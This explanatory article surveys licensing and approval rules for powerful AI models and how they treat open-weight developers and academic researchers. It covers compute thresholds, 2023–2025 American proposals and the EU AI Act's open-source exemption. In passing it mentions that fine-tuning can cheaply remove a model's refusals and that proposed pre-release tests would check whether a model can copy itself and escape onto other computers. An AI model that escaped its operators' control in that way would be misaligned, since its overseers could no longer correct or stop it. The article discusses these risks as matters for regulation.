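# Exemptions for open-source developers and academic researchers in AI licensing and approval rules

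## How AI licensing rules work and who asks to be exempt

AI licensing and approval rules are enacted or proposed laws that require developers to get a public authority's consent before they build or release a powerful AI model. Governments already require such consent for new drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed similar rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Two groups have regularly asked for exemptions, which are provisions that free a named actor, activity or kind of release from some or all of a rule's duties. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download argue that the duties suit companies selling a service and would stop open publication altogether. Academic researchers argue that they sell nothing and that regulators depend on their work to understand the technology.

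### From registration to a licence

The mildest rules only require developers to keep the government informed. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a registration scheme that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell a national registry how large their model is, what data went into it, what tests they ran and what they know about its risks. They would not have to meet a standard or pass a test. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration is valid, so the government could quickly halt the model's use by suspending its registration.

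Other rules require developers to publish their safety plans, but no official has to approve a model before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares nine American, European and industry frameworks and finds that in all of them the developer writes a safety protocol, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses the model's dangerous capabilities and takes steps to reduce the risks.

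Review before release goes further, but how much further depends on what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. A June 2026 House draft relied on private auditors instead. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the draft gave no federal agency a veto.

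An activity that requires a licence is illegal until the authority permits it. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how this could work for AI, based on the American system for certifying aircraft. Before a large training run, the developer would apply for authorisation with a timeline, a forecast of the model's capabilities and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before issuing a document setting out how the developer may deploy the model.

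Under an approval rule, a developer may not train, release or use a model until an authority has licensed it, reviewed it or declined to block it. Licensing qualifies, and so does a waiting period in which the authority may object, because the release is lawful only if the authority doesn't object. Requirements to register or publish a safety plan do not qualify, because a developer that files complete papers can proceed whatever officials think of the model. A compulsory evaluation without a veto is a borderline case, because it can delay a release but not prevent it. *Certified Safe* uses a stricter definition that excludes such evaluations, since it requires the regulator's explicit approval.

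A rule can work like licensing even when it is called something else. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues use pesticides as an example in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it accepts them. Something similar happened with AI in 2026. A White House executive order in June set up voluntary testing and, according to the Hoover Institution, said it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Yet OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request, and the press reported a go-ahead for the broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress regards this as government approval in practice.

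A licence can also apply at different stages. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. It sees a case for a development licence because a model can be stolen before its release, and because companies use models internally and test them on a small scale long before launch. The stage matters a great deal to the two groups asking for exemptions. A university laboratory that trains and studies a model but never releases it would need a development licence but not a deployment licence. A company that publishes its model would need both.

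Rules may also grow stricter over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment and eventually need approval in advance. An exemption that legislators grant when developers only have to file a short form could still be in the statute when developers need a licence.

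### Weights, open-weight and open-source

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The weights amount to a single computer file, so anyone who copies it gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence terms and whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code. "Open-source" is a narrower term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Its version 1.0 requires that anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make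 those freedoms real, the developer must supply three things:

- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data themselves need not all be public. A developer may describe data that it cannot share.

Many models that their makers call open fail this definition. Some have restrictive licences. Meta announced Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, but Fortune (2023) reported that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence from Meta, and that nobody could use the model to improve other large language models. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected to the commercial limits and the list of forbidden uses. Its later statement, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still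 not Open Source*, found the same faults in the Llama 3 licences and complained that newer terms shut out people in the European Union. Other models fail because parts are missing. Hadfield notes that developers often publish weights while hiding the data and methods behind them.

The scope of an open-source exemption depends on how it defines "open". If "open" means downloadable, the exemption covers Llama. The Open Source Initiative's definition would exclude Llama and any model released without its training code. It also requires a licence to allow use "for any purpose", so a developer who adds a ban on dangerous uses could lose the exemption. The EU AI Act has its own test for open-source licences.

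### Why a release of weights is final

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, which receive users' requests and send back answers. The company can therefore keep records, refuse requests, close an abuser's account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things for downloaded copies. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

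Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that safeguards trained into a model are unreliable once other people can modify it. Users can remove a model's refusals at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. They can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose. Licence terms offer limited help. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

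Aviation and drug regulators keep monitoring a product after they approve it. An AI regulator could do much less of this after a developer releases a model's weights. It could order the developer to stop distributing them and press websites to take them down, but it could not reach the copies already on private machines. Hadfield's registration scheme has the same problem. A buyer's software might check a model's status each time it calls a company's server, but Hadfield leaves open whether the law should require such checks when a business downloads an open-weight model and runs it in-house. The decision before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

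The permanence of open models, which troubles regulators, is useful to scientists. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) opposes special treatment for open models but says they offer researchers a model that stays the same during an experiment, results that others can reproduce, and access to the model's internal workings. By contrast, an owner who keeps a model behind a server can change or remove it at any time.

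### Compute thresholds

An approval rule has to identify the models it covers, preferably before they are trained. Many rules use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why: developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it rises with both a model's capability and the money invested in it.

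For a standard language model the estimate takes one line:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct the error.

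Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, makes a convenient example. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That matches Meta's own figure. It is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, but well under half of the 10^26 that American laws and bills usually use to define a frontier model. The EU also has a much lower threshold for counting a model as general-purpose at all. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video from text.

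For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) explains in its estimates. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would need about a tenth of Llama's compute on the same text and would stay below the EU threshold. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

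The Commission counts toward a model's total the compute spent on generating private synthetic training data and, where a developer builds on existing weights, the compute that produced them. It leaves out failed experiments, safety testing and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a large one without the large model's training compute counting toward its total. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened for other reasons too, including that some models do more of their reasoning after training. They would use thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

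### Four ways to exempt a developer

An actor-based exemption covers certain kinds of developers, such as universities and public research institutes. It is easy to check, but it does not settle whether the exemption still applies when a university works with a company or gives the company the model.

An exemption based on licence depends on the terms of release. It covers non-profit laboratories such as Ai2 and EleutherAI as well as companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, because they all publish models. An exemption based on activity covers research or testing, regardless of who does it. Atkinson would reject openness as a ground for exemption and keep only a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research, protecting those who meet stated conditions.

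A size exemption covers developers below a threshold of compute, revenue or spending. Drafters often write it into the definition of who is covered by the rules, without using the word "exemption". A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only "dominant" platforms, judged by users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

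Suppose a university institute trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then publishes the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use.

| Ground for exemption | Result for the institute |
|---|---|
| Actor: universities | Exempt |
| Licence: free use for any purpose | Not exempt, because of the ban on commercial use |
| Activity: research before release | Exempt during training and testing, but not once the weights are public |
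| Size: compute below a threshold | Exempt at 10^26 FLOP, not exempt at 10^25 |

If a large company released the identical model with no restrictions on use, the first two answers would swap.

Supporters of exemptions argue that the cost of a licence falls hardest on those with the least money and could, as Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns, leave the market to a handful of rich companies. They say exempting open-source developers and researchers keeps rivals in business and lets outsiders continue examining the technology.

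Opponents argue that these exemptions create a loophole, because a model's capacity for catastrophic harm depends on what it can do, regardless of who trained it or which licence it carries. They also argue that exempting open-weight models removes the check from releases that nobody can take back.

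## The first American licensing proposals, 2023 to 2025

Licensing became a serious proposal in Congress on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about six months after ChatGPT launched. Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Over the next two years, companies, researchers, senators and an advocacy group each proposed a scheme, and these schemes treated small, open and academic developers quite differently.

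### OpenAI's threshold

In spoken remarks, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold". The registration option allowed something much milder than the agency he had described aloud.

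Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover. Altman replied that it should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models to cover, though Congress would have to move it as algorithms improved. He preferred a capability threshold and, when pressed, gave as examples a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents.

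Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) took the same position, arguing that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Above that threshold, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

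This size exemption would have helped open-source developers and academics because their models were weaker than OpenAI's, but an open project that crossed the threshold would have needed a licence like anyone else. Altman also told Senator Peter Welch that small developers would still have to comply with some rules, since a smaller model can also cause great harm.

Critics suspected that a company asking for licences, and suggesting where they should start, was protecting itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, favoured licensing on the model of drug approval but warned of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they were meant to restrain. Marcus said the burden could become so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Altman gave this worry some support when asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the most advanced models.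 He saw both benefits and dangers, and one benefit he named was that the government would have fewer developers to watch.

Altman responded to the charge of self-protection by saying that the threshold would spare rivals. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that it would be a mistake to impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He left Congress to choose the capabilities that would set the threshold. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want to require licences for what models could do at the time, so OpenAI's own GPT-4 would not have needed one either.

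The reply is sound for developers who stay well behind the leaders. But a start-up or open-source project that caught up with OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. How much this would protect the leaders depends on what the licence costs compared with training such a model, and on whether a model with public weights could ever get one, which Altman's proposal did not address.

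### Microsoft, the researchers and the Senate framework

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI* later that May. Its five-point plan, as summarised in GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*, included licensing for powerful foundation models and obligations for the operators of AI infrastructure. Another point was to give academics and non-profits more computing resources for research. A licensing exemption would not meet that need, because exempt universities would still have to pay for chips.

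Neither company's proposal became law, and both companies changed their emphasis. Microsoft still supported a coordinated global licensing regime in October 2023, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. The following spring, Microsoft (2024) told a US government inquiry that widely available model weights drive innovation and can help improve AI safety and security. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and warned against letting ill-considered rules slow American AI (Fortune, 2025). At that hearing, he and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). OpenAI has since argued that America needs both open and closed models and that a federal framework should not entrench incumbents, the risk that concerned Marcus in 2023.

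The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, made the research case for licensing only a narrow class of models. Its authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as those whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, so a model can qualify even if it comes from a non-profit university or has an open licence. They also argued that a dangerous capability is hard to stop from spreading once it exists, which is a reason for caution about open release. They recommended safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement, with licensing as one possibility. The paper's distinction between development and deployment licences reappears in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill.

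Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, proposed a lower threshold for licensing than Altman wanted. Their framework of 8 September 2023 would have restricted work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Uses such as face recognition would also have needed a licence. Applicants would have had to test models for potential harm before deployment, disclose failures afterwards and, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, comply with audits by the oversight body.

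GPT-4 was the best model on the market in September 2023, so few open or academic developers were near a licensing threshold set at its level. By July 2024, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was, by Meta's account, comparable in quality to GPT-4. A licence requirement tied to GPT-4's level would therefore have applied to open releases within a year, unless someone had raised the threshold. Open-source models complicated the licensing question, according to a note published at the time by the law-firm publisher JD Supra. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, Inside Privacy (2023) reported, but Congress never enacted the framework. The two senators' 2025 bill required testing instead of a licence.

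### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The most detailed scheme of the period came from an advocacy group. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill for members of Congress to adopt. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced a new federal agency, monitoring of AI hardware, criminal penalties and emergency powers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a post on the blog thezvi, went through the text section by section. The bill sorted models into four tiers:

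| Tier | Models | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | 10^24 FLOP or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan; test monthly; stop and report on reaching 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
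| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

The first threshold was low. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded it by a factor of 38, and many much smaller models would exceed it too. Mowshowitz, who broadly supports this kind of regulation, thought it should have been higher.

A high-concern model would need up to four permits, covering the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit would apply only to the hardware or model described in the application, and a substantial change would require a new one. A panel of three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill calls AI judges, would score each application with help from technical evaluators and decide within 60 days. They could approve it, attach conditions, request revisions or refuse. An applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

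The bill had a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that eligibility depended on what a system was for, although the danger comes from what it can do. Jules Robins, another reader he quotes, argued for example that forecasting supply and demand well might require a model of how the whole world works, so a developer could train a very general system under a narrow description.

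Researchers and open-source developers got less: they would be exempt from application fees but would still have to apply. A university laboratory would need permission to train a high-concern model and to keep its weights, even if it never released the model. For open-source models, the bill required officials to consider both the benefits of collaborative, transparent development and the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model, and it barred automatic approvals or denials. Its civil liability provisions ruled out openness as a defence.

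Mowshowitz argued that this even-handed clause could not work alongside the bill's own scoring criteria. The panel would judge a deployment partly on these points:

- whether the model would stay "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended;
- whether the developer could trace its use;
- whether the developer could keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws;
- whether the developer could prevent later changes, such as fine-tuning, that make it more dangerous;
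- whether the developer could monitor the model and shut it down.

A developer who publishes weights cannot promise any of these. Mowshowitz counted five of the eight original criteria that an open model would fail, and he concluded that the law would have to forbid open release in the high-concern tier. He thought that was the right result and saw the clause as an attempt to avoid saying so. If he is right about the scoring, the fee exemption would have been worth very little to open developers at the frontier, because their applications would almost certainly have been rejected.

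Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute reached a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the debate. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Chilson objected that open-source projects would somehow have to identify and track all their users. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, called this false, citing the fee exemption and the instruction that regulators apply the rules fairly to open approaches. Neither provision resolves Chilson's objection, because traceability was one of the criteria and an open project would lose marks for lacking it. But Chilson overstated the bill's reach, since a project in the low-concern tier would have no obligations under it.

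Mowshowitz also worried about newcomers, because the panel could consider an applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, and so could refuse a developer who met the technical requirements. He feared that officials would favour insiders or shut out people they disliked. This discretion matters for small and academic applicants even if they pay no fees, because a new laboratory lacks an established company's record. Mowshowitz wanted more fixed requirements and less scoring, though he accepted that developers can game fixed rules and that the agency would need some discretion.

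The libertarian Cato Institute objected to the whole idea. Its analyst Will Duffield called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning rules that require government permission before someone may speak or publish. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark, dismissed it as the kind of thing Cato says about every bill. Duffield's short statement gives no argument, but the objection is most plausible for open release, where the developer's whole activity is publication. Exempting open-source developers from fees would not address this objection, because they would still need permission to publish.

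Chilson noted in 2024 that the bill had no sponsor in Congress. The Center for AI Policy then replaced it with its *Model Legislation* (2025), which kept the permits, the hardware monitoring and the emergency powers but based the permits on audits by independent private firms.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for the tests, possibly including code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

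The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark, and a bad report would not by itself make the release illegal. This is the borderline case of a compulsory evaluation without a veto. That might have changed, because within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing.

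The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". A developer who gives the weights away therefore has the same duties as one who sells access.

The bill's effect on research is less obvious. It has no exemption for universities or non-profits, and its definition of a developer covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered model for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The duties can begin when someone takes steps to start a training run. Few universities would attempt a run of 10^26 operations, so the bill is more likely to reach them when they modify an existing model. If a company published the weights of a model above the threshold and a university laboratory fine-tuned them, the laboratory might count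 as a developer too, and the bill doesn't say how much change is "substantial". Sharing the fine-tuned model with a partner university would then be deployment, because it gives someone outside the laboratory access.

A university could argue that a model it only studies is not for use in commerce, but it would be taking a considerable risk, since the minimum fine is the same for a laboratory as for Google. Drafters can avoid this problem fairly easily. For example, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives does not treat access as deployment if it is given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

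The Senate referred the 2025 bill to its Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it there in June 2026. Senator Blackburn's office also included the testing programme in broader legislation it drafted, alongside rules on children's safety and chatbots.

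## The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models through duties and supervision, without requiring a licence. A developer whose model reaches the compute threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission may evaluate a model before its release, but the Act does not make release conditional on the result, so its rules for models are not an approval rule.

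The Act has separate exemptions for open-source models and open-source AI systems, and a developer may qualify for one without the other. A model is the trained component, and a system is a finished application built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

### Systems: Article 2(12)

Under Article 2(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences. It makes exceptions for:

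- systems that Article 5 prohibits, such as those used for social scoring;
- high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or law enforcement;
- systems covered by Article 50, which interact directly with people or generate content such as text and images.

*What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide published by Linux Foundation Europe, shows that the systems the exemption still covers, such as spam filters, are in the Act's lowest risk category and would have no obligations even without it. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". An open-source chatbot still has to tell people they are talking to a machine, and an open-source image generator still has to mark its output as artificial.

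The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to an approval requirement. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, in some cases with an outside body, and enter it in an EU database. Open-source developers are not exempt from these steps, though Osborne notes that they go far beyond what such developers normally do. However, Article 25(4) frees the supplier of an open-source tool or component, other than a general-purpose model, from documenting it for a company that builds it into a high-risk system.

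### Models: Articles 53(2) and 54(6)

The Act's duties for models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the European market, wherever they are based. Publishing weights counts as placing a model on the market, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a first upload to a public repository as an example. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the website that hosts it. If several organisations build a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider.

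These duties generally begin at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. A university that trains a small language model may therefore have none of these duties, even without the exemption.

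Above that threshold, the exemption removes only some duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the four main duties, and Article 54 also requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream firms, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
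| Authorised representative in the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports and security, Articles 52 and 55 | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model, and the authorities can ask to see it. The second set of information is for downstream firms, which build the model into their own products and need to understand what it can and cannot do. A small laboratory outside Europe may benefit most from the third exemption, because it would otherwise have to appoint a representative in the EU before publishing a free model.

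The two duties that remain for open-source models both concern training data. European copyright law lets rights-holders opt their works out of text and data mining, and a developer must have a policy for detecting and respecting these opt-outs. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission says these duties remain because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer complied with copyright law.

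The French open-source consultancy inno3 considers the exclusion of open AI "largely formal" because these two duties still apply. That is fair for a project that already publishes good documentation, as many do, and whose main difficulty is tracing its data. It is less fair to the exemption as a whole, because a developer that would rather not describe its training and testing to regulators benefits from publishing the weights.

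### Systemic risk: Article 51

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Designation matters for open-weight models because a developer can make a strong model with less compute than the threshold.

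The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it against attempts to misuse it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. The provider must also prepare the required documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The European Commission states in its published answers on the guidelines that these duties apply whether or not the model is open-source.

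Some of these duties fit open weights badly. Protecting weights from theft makes sense only before they are published, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance, ends its security measures once the weights are available for download. But the duty to reduce risk continues throughout the model's life, although the developer has no control over downloaded copies. An open developer therefore has to do most of its risk reduction before release.

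A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category despite passing the threshold. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks for evidence such as benchmark results. It considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and whether the model is still among the most advanced. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The duties continue while the Commission decides.

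Unlike Altman's 2023 proposal, the Act imposes duties on general-purpose models below its upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it exempts open-source developers from some of these duties. Above that threshold, it treats open and closed developers alike. The exemption therefore matters mainly for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, where the duties it removes are mostly paperwork.

### How the exemption was negotiated

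The European Parliament wanted a stricter rule for open-source models. Its negotiating position of June 2023 exempted "AI components" under free and open-source licences, unless a provider sold them as part of a high-risk or otherwise regulated system. But the exemption did not cover foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models, so their developers would have had to assess and reduce risks and register their models.

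GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future, which host or build open models, objected in July 2023 in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked for requirements on foundation models in proportion to how developers build and use them, and for room to test research models in realistic conditions. They also wanted the Act to state that sharing components in public repositories does not by itself make developers subject to it.

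In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral AI, a French company that had released open-weight models, argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. The German company Aleph Alpha also lobbied against strict rules for models. By contrast, organisations of authors and other rights-holders pushed for developers to disclose what they had trained on.

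The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Algolia's *Article 2*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, contains an earlier version of Article 2(12), which by then exempted "AI systems" instead of "AI components". The text no longer included Parliament's sentence about foundation models. Open-source models received their own exemption, which excluded models with systemic risk.

Mistral and its allies failed to keep binding rules for models out of the Act, but the compromise spared developers of smaller open models most of the paperwork. Rights-holders secured a requirement that both open and closed developers have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training content. Repository hosts got less than they wanted. According to Osborne, offering a component through an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation under recital 103, part of the Act's explanatory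 preamble. This protects the exemption for developers who upload models, but the upload can still make them providers under the Commission's later guidelines.

### Which licences qualify

The Act left the meaning of a free and open-source licence rather vague, and the European Commission tried to settle it in the July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

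A licence must give everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- use only for research or other non-commercial purposes;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- an extra licence for companies above a certain number of users;
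- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The third example covers the Llama licences, even though hardly any company is large enough to reach Meta's cap. The first would disqualify many academic releases, including the one from the imaginary university institute whose licence forbids commercial use. Researchers often choose such a licence to stop companies profiting from their work, but in Europe they lose the exemption by doing so.

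A developer may still require users to credit it and to release modified versions under the same or similar terms. It may also check users' identities for safety reasons, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

The Commission also accepts some licence restrictions on dangerous uses. These restrictions must address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, be proportionate to that risk, and rest on objective criteria that do not single out particular users. The Open Source Initiative is stricter, so a licence that forbids helping to build biological weapons could meet the Commission's conditions but not the Initiative's. Llama 2's ban on using the model to improve other language models would be much harder to defend as a safety measure.

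The guidelines are not entirely consistent on this point. The Commission allows no restrictions except those on attribution and onward distribution when it explains the right to use a model, but introduces the safety exception a few paragraphs later. A cautious developer who wants the exemption would keep any list of forbidden uses short and record the risk that justifies each one.

#### Monetisation

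A developer can also lose the exemption by making money from the model in ways the Commission treats as monetisation, which include more than charging for downloads. Dual licensing counts if academics use the model free and businesses pay. So does requiring users to buy support or maintenance, or offering the model only on the developer's own website with a fee or paid advertisements. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially.

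Selling support, extra tools or a premium version with advanced features does not count as monetisation, as long as people can use the free model without buying anything. Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of business, do not count either.

The Commission's reading was more generous than some developers had reason to expect. Three months before the guidelines, Osborne warned readers not to expect the exemption if they monetised their open-source components. Under the guidelines, a large company can publish a model to attract customers, sell a better one and still claim the exemption for the first. The test protects free access to a particular model but does not reserve the exemption for small or non-profit developers, so it does little for those who want exemptions to favour weaker competitors.

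#### What the developer must publish

Finally, the developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use. The European Commission expects this information to cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. The developer does not have to publish the training data or training code, so a model can qualify as open-source under the Act and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

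### When a modifier becomes a provider

Developers often modify open-weight models, but the Act does not specify when doing so gives them a provider's duties. The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

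Someone who does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it instead uses one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the modification and the new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold.

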